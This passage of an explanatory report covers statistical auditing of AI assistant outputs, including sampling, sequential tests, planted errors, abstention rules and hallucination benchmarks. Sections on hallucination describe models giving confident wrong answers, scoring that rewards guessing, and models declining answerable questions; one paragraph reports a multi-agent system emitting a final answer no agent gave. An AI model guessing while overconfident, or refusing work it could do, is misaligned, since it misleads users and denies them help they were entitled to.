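By the rule of three, a firm that finds no errors in 300 checks can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 error-free checks. If its checkers catch only 40% of errors, they would find errors in only 0.04% of outputs when the true rate is 0.1%, so the firm would need about 7,490 error-free checks.

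Medicine has long used the rule for complications and side effects that nobody has seen yet. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons to remember it when they read of a zero complication rate, and recommended it for samples larger than 30. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, which amounts to asking about the catch rate.

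The result is an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that using it to assign frequencies to side effects nobody has observed can make them seem more common than they are. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that limits for separate groups don't combine well, because each is pessimistic and the effect compounds. If a firm has four equally large types of task and finds no errors in 300 checks of each, the limit for each type is 1%, but the limit for the overall error rate, based on all 1,200 checks, is 0.25%.

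Requiring a sample with no errors can also reject good assistants. One with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, would get through 2,995 checks without an error only 22% of the time. The firm can allow one error if it decides to before checking starts, but it then needs about 4,740 checks to support the same claim.

### Spending checks where they matter

Few firms can make thousands of checks a month, so they have to choose which outputs to check. One approach is to divide outputs into groups, called strata, by how much harm an error could do, and check a larger share of the outputs in the riskier groups. This skews the raw results, but weighting can correct them.

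Suppose an assistant produces 9,000 routine replies and 1,000 payments, and staff check 300 of each. They find three wrong replies (1%) and 15 wrong payments (5%). The raw error rate of 18 in 600, or 3%, overstates the overall error rate because payments make up half the sample but only a tenth of the outputs. Each checked reply represents 30 replies, and each checked payment represents about 3.3 payments. The estimated total is therefore 3 × 30 + 15 × 3.33, or about 140 errors in 10,000 outputs (1.4%).

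In general, the firm should weight each checked output in proportion to one divided by its chance of selection. This works for any set of chances, as long as the firm knows them and none is zero. If staff never check a certain type of output, weighting can't correct for its absence.

A firm can also stratify answers by the model's own confidence, but staff may then check only the uncertain answers and miss errors in the confident ones. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, avoided this by sampling at random within every confidence band. In an October 2026 simulation, they used GPT-5.5's answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions; 80.54% of the answers were right. They treated only a few of the verdicts as known and repeated each kind of audit 5,000 times.

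With 200 checks, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points when each confidence band got the same number of checks, and by 2.46 points when each band got checks in proportion to its size. Most answers fell into a few bands, so splitting the checks equally wasted many of them on bands that hardly affected the overall estimate.

Choi and colleagues don't compare this with a plain random sample, but the standard formula gives an error of about 2.8 points for a random sample of 200 answers. Reaching 2.46 points would take a random sample of about 250. Proportional strata therefore saved about a fifth of the labels, while equal strata did worse than ignoring confidence. The method requires only that more confident answers are right more often, so the model's confidence doesn't have to be calibrated.

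Another study from October 2026, *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026), reports a much larger saving. It used 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, where landowners can earn money for biodiversity on their land. Some mistakes in these records matter much more than others. Labeling a cow as a lion makes the land appear to have a rare species, whereas confusing two common and closely related animals may change little. The submitted labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, which fell to 4.94 after experts corrected them.

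Lin and colleagues' method groups the records by label and camera station, and updates its plan after every check. A group's chance of selection depends on how many unchecked records it has and how uncertain their contribution to the final score is. The method draws a fixed share of the checks at random from all remaining records, in case the predictions are wrong.

The method needed a median of 603 checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, 85% fewer than the 4,021 needed by an earlier method that also lets auditors stop at any time. Not all of the reduction comes from better choices of which records to check, because the two methods also calculate their intervals differently. An ordinary interval would have needed 1,481 checks, but it relies on an approximation and doesn't account for auditors looking at the results repeatedly. The researchers replayed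 audits on records that experts had already corrected, so the reduction could be quite different for an AI assistant.

### Monitoring without false alarms

An ordinary 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time if the auditor fixes the number of checks in advance and calculates the interval once, at the end. Someone who watches a dashboard recalculates it after every check. Each recalculation could produce a misleading interval by chance, and the watcher is likely to act on the first one that looks alarming.

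The effect can be large. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, a paper accepted for a conference in February 2027, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027) simulated 200 streams of up to 3,000 tasks and recalculated the interval after each task. Every ordinary interval contained the true rate in only 53.5% of the streams. In the rest, someone watching continuously would have seen at least one interval that excluded the true rate.

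A sequential test solves this with a rule that stays valid however often people look at the results. Factories already had a version of it. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes plans in which an inspector checks one item at a time and, after each, accepts the batch, rejects it or takes another item.

One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets that the assistant is worse than it should be. Suppose a firm wants an alarm if its checkers find errors in more than 1% of outputs. The gambler starts with $1. Each error multiplies the balance by 4.96, and each correct output multiplies it by 0.96. If the error rate is exactly 1%, the bet is fair:

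0.01 × 4.96 + 0.99 × 0.96 = 1

If the rate is lower, the gambler loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The firm can therefore look at the balance after every check and raise the alarm when it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Three errors in the first 47 checks would trigger the alarm. If the true error rate were 5%, the alarm would come after about 90 checks on average.

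A confidence sequence extends this idea to a full interval. It tests every possible error rate with bets in both directions and keeps the rates that the bets have not ruled out. In the simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the confidence sequence contained the true rate at every look in 99.5% of streams. It is wider than an ordinary confidence interval, so an auditor who will look only once should use the ordinary interval.

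A long run of correct outputs also makes the alarm slow to respond to new problems. After 200 correct outputs in a row, the gambler has less than a tenth of a cent left, and the assistant would have to make seven errors in a row to trigger the alarm. The firm should therefore restart the gambler with $1 every month and whenever the model changes. Each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one could reach 46% over a year of monthly restarts. Raising the threshold to $200 cuts this to about 6%, but real problems then take longer to detect.

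### Two protocols for auditing with AI graders

Two protocols from November 2026 combine confidence sequences with automated graders and random checks made with unequal probabilities. Ameur and colleagues designed theirs to compare AI agents. They argue that auditors can't safely measure a grader's error rates once and then use them to correct the results of every agent, because agents work in different ways and some kinds of work are harder to grade.

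Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures on both short and long tasks, but clears 90% of successes on short tasks and only 60% on long ones. Two agents each fail at 20% of their tasks, but one does only short tasks and the other only long ones. The grader flags 26% of the first agent's work and 50% of the second's. If an auditor corrects both figures with the rates from short tasks, using the formula from the previous section, the estimated error rates are 20% for the first agent and 50% for the second.

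Something similar may happen with real graders. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of three graders that judged the work of web agents. The graders passed 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Correcting each agent's success rate with the graders' error rates on other agents gave results that ranged from about 10 percentage points too high to 19 too low. Longer runs may differ in other ways, so length may not be the cause.

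The protocol avoids the problem by having people check some of each agent's own work:

1. The auditor fixes the set of tasks, and the grader judges every run.
2. People check a random pilot sample, with a known chance of selection for each run.
3. The auditor uses the pilot to find the kinds of run where the human verdict is hardest to predict, and gives these a higher chance of selection in a second random sample. Every run keeps some chance.
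4. The auditor starts with a predicted verdict for every run and corrects the predictions using the human checks.
5. The auditor tracks each agent with a confidence sequence and reports the range of ranks it could hold, not just a single order.

The correction in step 4 works like the two-stage sampling described in the section on search summaries, but runs have unequal chances of selection. Suppose we predict from the grader's verdict that a run has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the run has a 5% chance of being selected for checking. If a person checks it and finds it wrong, the difference between the finding and the prediction is 1 minus 0.1, or 0.9. That difference counts 20 times, because on average 19 similar runs go unchecked for each one checked.

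Ameur and colleagues tested this on four simulated agents. When they corrected for grader errors using one set of error rates, the estimates were off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts, even though the rates were exactly right on average. With random human checks, the average bias was below 0.3 percentage points for every agent.

Measuring the grader separately on each kind of run would help, but it takes many labels. In another simulation, which had 48 kinds of run, this approach was still off by an average of 7.7 points with 4,800 labelled runs. Checking a random 12% of the agent's own runs reduced the error to about 2 points. If an auditor has no human checks for some kinds of run, the protocol gives a range instead of a single figure. For example, if a fifth of an agent's work is of a kind nobody has tested the grader on, the range for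 its success rate is 20 points wide.

The second protocol comes from *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026). It was designed for any stream of items that AI models judge and people can check, not specifically for agents. People first check items at random until they have produced at least 30 labels. The method then estimates which items have the least predictable human verdicts and sends people more of those, again without ruling any item out. It updates a confidence sequence after every item, and the auditor can stop once the interval is narrow enough.

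Gao and colleagues replayed the method on three datasets that already had human labels. The table shows how many checks it took to get an interval ten percentage points wide.

| What the audit estimated | New protocol | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| How often a model's preferences matched people's | About 870 | About 1,100 |
| Average political leaning of news articles | 483 | 566 |
| Share of headlines containing misinformation | 616 | 742 |

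These savings of 15% to 21% are useful but don't change the scale of the task. In a separate simulation, checking the items whose human verdicts were hard to predict took 10.4% fewer labels than checking at random. Checking those where the AI judges were uncertain was no better than random, and checking those where the judges disagreed was markedly worse. A firm should therefore find out whether a model's uncertainty predicts its errors before using it to choose what to check.

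Neither protocol has evidence from live audits of working agents. Ameur and colleagues' main results come from simulations, and Gao and colleagues' come from simulations and replays. Both protocols also assume that people's verdicts are correct and that the system under review doesn't change. Restarting the audit after each update can satisfy the second assumption, but the first requires someone to check the verdicts.

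### Planted errors

At airports, software adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener reports them, and then tells the screener that the image was a test. A firm can estimate how often its staff catch errors in the same way, by putting outputs with known errors among those they check and measuring the share they find.

Suppose the staff in the report's first example, who found errors in 2% of the outputs they checked, also find 20 of 50 planted errors. Their estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 54%. The estimated true error rate is then 5%, but it could be anywhere from 3.7% to 7.2% because of the uncertainty about the catch rate alone. Only planting more errors can remove this part of the uncertainty. Choi and colleagues, who derive a similar correction for human checkers, note that a larger audit can't remove it.

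Their correction also accounts for false alarms, which a firm can measure by including outputs known to be correct among those checked. Alternatively, a second person can confirm each reported error before the firm counts it.

Planted errors may also help checkers stay attentive, because they give checkers something to find and feedback when they miss it. The improvement in the second round of the silent-defect study is some indirect evidence that such feedback works.

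The most serious objection is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. If a firm plants wrong dates and missing paragraphs but the assistant's real mistakes are subtle misreadings of a contract, the measured catch rate will be too high and the estimated error rate too low. Planting real errors from the past is better, but it probably still overstates the catch rate, because the hardest errors were never found and so can't be planted.

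Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people tend to look harder when they expect to find something. The measured catch rate may therefore not apply to weeks without planted errors, or to staff who don't know about the programme. As with code review, other drawbacks are surveillance and practice that helps only with planted errors.

A planted error could reach a customer if a checker misses it, so the firm has to tag every planted output and remove it automatically after the check. For agents that act on live systems, the firm can show the dangerous command without running it, as Anthropic did in its tester study.

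### A monthly plan for one assistant

Suppose an insurance broker uses an assistant that produces 10,000 outputs a month. It writes 8,000 summaries of phone calls, drafts 1,800 renewal letters that all go out at the end of the month, and prepares 200 changes to customers' policies. The broker has time for about 650 routine checks, which take 54 hours at five minutes each.

A mistaken policy change could leave someone uninsured, so staff check all 200 changes before they take effect. They also check 200 summaries and 200 letters, with half the letters coming from the 300 in which the assistant expressed the least confidence. A computer picks the letters and summaries at random within each group. The remaining 50 checks are of planted errors, spread across the month and modelled on mistakes from earlier months.

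In this invented month, staff find 15 real errors, and a second person confirms each one.

| Group | Outputs | Checked | Errors found | Outputs per check | Estimated errors that staff would find if they checked everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy changes | 200 | 200 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Letters, low confidence | 300 | 100 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Letters, other | 1,500 | 100 | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| Call summaries | 8,000 | 200 | 3 | 40 | 120 |
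| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 15 | | 172 |

The raw rate is 15 in 600, or 2.5%, but the weighted rate is 1.7%. Staff caught 30 of the 50 planted errors, or 60%. Dividing the weighted estimate of 172 errors by 0.6 gives about 287, or 2.9% of all outputs. This estimate assumes that staff are equally good at finding errors in every group. It may also be too low, because the planted errors nearly tripled the rate of mistakes in the pile, which may have kept staff unusually alert.

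Under the broker's rule, if more than three letters in a sample of 100 are wrong, staff check the rest of that group before posting it. If staff would find errors in 8% of a group's letters, that group has at most about a 4% chance of passing. The low-confidence group fails because six letters in its sample are wrong, so staff read its other 200 letters. This takes another 17 hours and should turn up about 12 more errors. The letters outside this group pass, and staff post them.

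For the summaries, the broker uses the gambling test with a limit of 1% and a threshold of $20. Three errors spread evenly over 200 checks don't trigger it. The error rate could still be above 1%, because three errors in 200 are compatible with a rate from about 0.5% to 4.3%, even before allowing for missed errors. If the same share of errors continued for six months with no change to the model, the range would narrow to about 0.9% to 2.4%.

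If the broker wanted only the most precise estimate of the total, it would give summaries about 310 of the 400 checks it splits between letters and summaries. Summaries are by far the largest group and cause most of the uncertainty. The broker gives up some precision to catch more mistakes in letters, which customers rely on.

By the end of the month, staff have found about 27 errors, including those from the extra letters, and about 260 remain. Nearly 200 of these are in call summaries, where the broker may be willing to accept them. But about three are probably in the policy changes, even though someone checked every change. A second person with the same catch rate, working independently, would find about two of the three on average.

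## Tests of whether a model declines to answer when unsure

The insurance broker's staff paid extra attention to letters in which the assistant had little confidence. An assistant can also abstain in such cases, either by declining them or by passing them to a person. Abstention suits people who rarely check because it leaves no wrong output for them to accept. But an assistant that abstains too often does little work, so it needs a rule for when to abstain.

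### Chow's rule

The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters and could reject a smudged one instead of guessing. Suppose that abstaining costs *a*, such as the wages of the person who takes over, and that a wrong answer costs *L*. If the model's answer has a probability *c* of being right, answering has an expected cost of (1 − *c*)*L*. Answering is cheaper than abstaining when

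(1 − *c*)*L* < *a*

Dividing both sides by *L* and rearranging gives

*c* > 1 − *a*/*L*

If abstaining costs $5 and an error costs $100, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 95%. Answering costs an average of $10 at 90% confidence and $2 at 98%.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It falls to 75% if an error costs $20 and rises to 99.5% if an error costs $1,000.

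The threshold also depends on how often users catch wrong answers before they do harm. If users catch 80% of them, an error that would cost $100 costs $20 on average, and 75% confidence is enough to justify answering. If nobody checks, every error costs the full $100. An assistant whose users rarely check should therefore abstain more often than one whose users check carefully.

The person who takes over may also make mistakes. If they get a share *h* of cases wrong, the expected loss from abstaining is *a* + *hL*, and the threshold falls to 1 − *a*/*L* − *h*. If *h* were 3%, the threshold would be 92% instead of 95%.

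### Calibration and coverage

Chow's rule requires a calibrated model, meaning one whose confidence matches its actual chance of being right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Suppose an overconfident model reports 96% confidence in answers that are right only 80% of the time. It will give those answers at an average cost of $20 each, when abstaining would have cost $5.

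Further training can worsen a model's calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after its initial training on text, but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Testers can measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by plotting error against coverage, the share of answers kept. They sort the answers by confidence, keep only the most confident ones, and record the error rate among those, repeating this for different shares.

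Suppose a calibrated model is 99% confident in its answers to 500 questions, 97% confident for 200, 80% for another 200 and 50% for the last 100. The costs below are again based on $5 per abstention and $100 per error.

| Lowest confidence at which the model answers | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | $3,000 |
| 97% | 70% | 11 | 1.6% | $2,600 |
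| 80% | 90% | 51 | 5.7% | $5,600 |
| 50% | 100% | 101 | 10.1% | $10,100 |

Chow's threshold of 95% gives the second row, which has the lowest cost. Declining 300 questions prevents 90 of the 101 errors, or 89%. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) uses the percentage of errors prevented, along with coverage and accuracy on the accepted cases, to judge a medical system that can defer to a person. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the error rate would stay at about 10% in every row.

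Deferring helps only if the person or model that takes over does better on the deferred questions. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested a small model that answered 92.7% of 1,218 prompts correctly. Passing its least confident 10% of answers to another model, Gemma 4 31B, raised the combined accuracy to 93.4%, a net gain of about eight prompts. Passing half of its answers to Gemma lowered the combined accuracy to 87.7%, because Gemma alone was right only 87.5% of the time.

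### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers on a 100-question test and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It will score about 70 if it guesses and 60 if it admits that it doesn't know. A developer who tries to raise such scores will tend to produce a model that guesses. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing false information.

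Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so it has to have seen each one in training. The researchers show mathematically that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They argue that a finished assistant could avoid such errors by learning to decline.

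Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with confidence *c* then gains from answering if

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

which simplifies to *c* > *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) With a 3-point penalty, the model that guesses in the example scores 60 + 10 − 90 = −20, and the one that declines still scores 60.

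This is Chow's rule in another form. Declining scores one point less than a correct answer, so *a* is 1. A wrong answer scores 1/(1 − *t*) points less than a correct one, which is *L*, so 1 − *a*/*L* equals *t*.

Other tests already penalised errors, but Kalai and colleagues want well-known tests, such as the coding benchmark SWE-bench, to do so too and to state the penalty in their instructions. If the penalty isn't stated, either a cautious model or a bold one can score higher, depending on which penalty the tester chose.

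Kalai and colleagues accept that any threshold is arbitrary, since the harm from an error depends on who is asking and why, but they argue that a threshold is still fair if the model is given it in advance. Scoring answers only as right or wrong still makes sense for some tasks. If a computer will check a mathematical proof anyway, a failed attempt does little harm and the model should try.

How much of the guessing comes from tests is also unclear. Kalai and colleagues prove that right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing, but they don't measure how strongly test scores influence training. A developer can reward a model for declining to answer however public tests are scored. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported in September on two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Among questions not answered correctly, the share of wrong answers fell from 92%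 for Sol to 51% for Astra, without a loss of accuracy. Most of the popular tests had not changed their scoring by then, as far as these sources show. But the result comes from a test that penalises wrong guesses, so it could also mean that such tests discourage guessing.

### The AA-Omniscience test

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) asks difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models have to answer from memory, so the results are of little use for judging assistants that can search the web. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no deduction for declining. This is equivalent to the scheme Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a confidence threshold of 50%.

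Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, also reports what it calls a hallucination rate. This is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

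The calculation leaves out every correct answer, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of all answers are wrong. The hypothetical models below show how much this matters.

| Correct answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 5.9% | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| 60% | 59% | 23.6% | 16.4% | 28.2% |
| 60% | 4% | 1.6% | 38.4% | 2.6% |
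| 30% | 15% | 10.5% | 59.5% | 25.9% |

The model in the first row has a much higher hallucination rate than the one in the last row, but it gives barely half as many wrong answers. The rate only measures what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer, so one also needs the model's accuracy to know how often users will get a wrong answer.

The published scores for some real models are enough to calculate the share of all questions each model got wrong. The last column shows what their scores would be with the 9-point penalty that goes with a 90% threshold. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

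| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score | Score with a 9-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 | about 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 | about 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 | about −90 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 46 | about −130 |

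Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but Fable 5.1 gave about ten times as many wrong answers. Fable 5.1 is also right more often, so someone who checks every answer might prefer it, but Argon would be much safer for someone who never checks. The last column is only a rough guide, because the models might have declined more often if the instructions had stated a 9-point penalty.

Scores have risen quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54, although the new version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy. Hallucination rates also depend on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which used the old version in September, reported a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon, compared with 4% on the new version.

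Developers may define "hallucination rate" differently. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day. The model's rate on AA-Omniscience was 51%. These figures can't be compared without knowing which questions and denominator OpenAI used.

Tests seem to be moving in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in its main index of model ability, 10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating. If the second part is 100% minus the hallucination rate, it has more effect than its small weight suggests, because a model that gets half the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 10% would raise its score with another guess only if that guess had a better than 53% chance of being right. Artificial Analysis has also added an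 option to decline to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten tests that Kalai and colleagues examined.

### Ways to make a model abstain

A developer can tell the model to decline when it lacks evidence. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested this on 50 items. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini no longer answered when they should have abstained, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The test was small and the models are old. A model can also ignore such an instruction, as the example of Kalai's birthday shows.

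In confidence elicitation, software asks the model how confident it is in each answer, such as "85% sure", and withholds answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. This takes little effort and works with any model that can follow the request, but the stated confidence may be badly calibrated. Developers who can access the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers can use those instead.

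Another method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. The three different dates a model gave for Kalai's birthday would have shown that it was guessing. But this method misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, so at least five attempts gave the same wrong number. Repetition also multiplies the compute needed for each answer.

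*Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) has the model check its knowledge of different aspects of the question for conflicts, then decide whether to abstain before it writes an answer. The method failed most often because the model's knowledge included false information, which may not conflict with anything else.

Developers can also train a model to report its confidence accurately. After each answer, the model states a confidence *q*, and training deducts the square of the gap between *q* and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the true probability of being right is *p*, the average deduction is

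*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second part doesn't depend on *q*, so the model does best by reporting its true probability. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average deduction is 0.24 if the reported confidence is 60% and about 0.36 if it is 95%. The model could still avoid deductions by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Adding one point for each correct answer prevents this, because the average reward for reporting the true probability is then *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

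A conformal threshold takes whatever confidence the model reports and sets a cutoff with a statistical guarantee. Suppose a firm wants at most 2% of requests to get a wrong answer. People label the model's answers to 999 past requests as right or wrong. The firm then lowers the cutoff as far as it can while no more than 19 of the wrong answers are above it. With *n* labelled requests, *W* wrong answers above the cutoff and a limit of *α*, the condition is

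(*W* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

The extra 1 allows for the model getting the next request wrong. If that request comes from the same source as the labelled ones, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. At most 20 of those get a wrong answer, so the chance of a wrong answer to the next request is at most 2%.

The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence scores are badly calibrated. Poor scores only raise the cutoff, so the model answers fewer requests. But the 2% limit applies to all requests, including those the model declines, so if it answers half of them, up to 4% of its answers could be wrong.

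The limit also applies only to the average across all types of request. If 90% of requests are simple and get wrong answers 1% of the time, while 10% concern drug doses and get wrong answers 11% of the time, the overall rate is 2%. A firm that needs to limit errors on drug doses specifically must label enough of those requests to set a separate cutoff for them.

The main assumption is that new requests come from the same mix as the labelled ones. It fails if users start asking about other subjects or the developer updates the model, and the model's reported confidence may not show this. The firm then has to label new answers and set the cutoff again.

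### What abstention does for people who rarely check

When an assistant flags the outputs it is unsure of, people with limited time to check can start with those. Suppose the assistant at the firm in the first section flags the 100 outputs it is least confident in, which contain 30 of the 50 errors, and staff check only those. At their usual 40% catch rate, they find 12 errors and leave 38, whereas random checks would leave 48.

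Staff looked at 18 of those 38 errors and missed them. The other 20 are confident errors, which nobody checked. Reading the flagged outputs more carefully can't find any of these 20, and people may take the absence of a flag as a sign that an output is correct. To learn how many confident errors there are, the firm also has to check a sample of the unflagged outputs.

Flagging more outputs doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the assistant flags 400 outputs, which contain 45 of the errors. Nearly nine in ten flags are now false alarms. If staff start to skim and their catch rate falls to 10%, they find only four or five errors, fewer than they did with 100 flags. This is a real concern because, in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the people who had seen the most permission prompts blocked the fewest commands.

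Declining to answer avoids some of this, because the user has no answer to accept unchecked, but it also makes the assistant less useful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, had the same share of acceptable responses (38.8%), but Llama declined more often and hallucinated on 30% of questions, compared with 59% for Gemma. Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models declined about half of the questions or more, which the paper considers excessive. Whether it is excessive depends on how often the models would have been right and how much harm an error would have done. A frustrated user may also take the question to another assistant that guesses.

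A response that declines to answer can still mislead. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that don't exist, and its researchers read 64 responses in which the model had abstained. Eleven of them (17%) still contained false information, for instance about related concepts.

In systems with several AI agents, an abstention or a warning also has to reach someone who acts on it. Wang and colleagues found that something flagged a problem in 31% of the failed runs they studied, but no response removed the error. They also searched 58 failed runs of one system for signs of crashes. In 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had given. (When an agent should refuse to act, rather than to answer, is a matter for the section on AI agents.)

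### How much human review a model needs

Two models with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review, because one may be better at flagging its own mistakes. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much work people must review for the whole system to reach a target reliability. Their method uses one set of cases to find the policy that meets the target with the least review. It then tests that policy, unchanged, on new cases, so that a policy can't pass just because it happened to suit the first set.

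In one test, 16 AI systems answered 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a stated confidence, which helped determine whether a clinician should review the case.

| Model | Accuracy without review | Cases needing review to reach 76% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
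| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

An ordinary ranking would put GPT-5.4 slightly ahead, but a hospital using it would have to review about a third more cases.

These percentages are surprisingly high for a gain of three or four points. If clinicians corrected every error they saw, reviewing a random 12% of cases would raise GPT-5.4's average to 76%. The READY figures are higher at least partly because a system has to pass the target by a statistical margin, and they probably also depend on the reviewers' accuracy. This makes them more useful for comparing models than for deciding how many clinicians to hire. A 76% target also leaves nearly a quarter of the verdicts wrong, which would be far too many for most medical decisions.

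### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer, or to rely on an answer they doubt. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI affects how willing they are to do so. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They could always leave a question blank or say that they didn't know. Some could also see answers from an AI model, and the researchers had chosen questions that it almost always got wrong.

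| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: saved AI answers on request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3: as 1b, with reminders of any stakes | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answers shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

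When money was at stake, people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. These stakes made them ask the AI less often and answer more accurately, but most still adopted its wrong answers. In the third experiment, people with money at stake got 27% of answers right without AI and 16% with it. Over six questions, that is an average loss of about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it.

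Without money at stake, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so the AI must have led some of them to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't sensibly relying on a good tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But participants got no feedback during the task, so they had no way of knowing this, and many will have known AI assistants to be right about other things. When a right answer wins 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, Chow's rule is to answer whenever confidence is above 50%. In the second experiment, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, so answering was consistent with the rule. The problem was their calibration, since only 17% of their answers were right.

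The effect may be smaller when the AI is usually right, when the stakes are higher or when people know the subject well, but the experiments tested none of these cases. In the experiments, the AI also never said "I don't know", so the results don't show whether people would accept that as readily as they accepted its answers. If people would, a model that declines to answer could restore some of the caution they lose when an answer is always available.

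## Aircraft and driverless cars: setting and proving a failure rate

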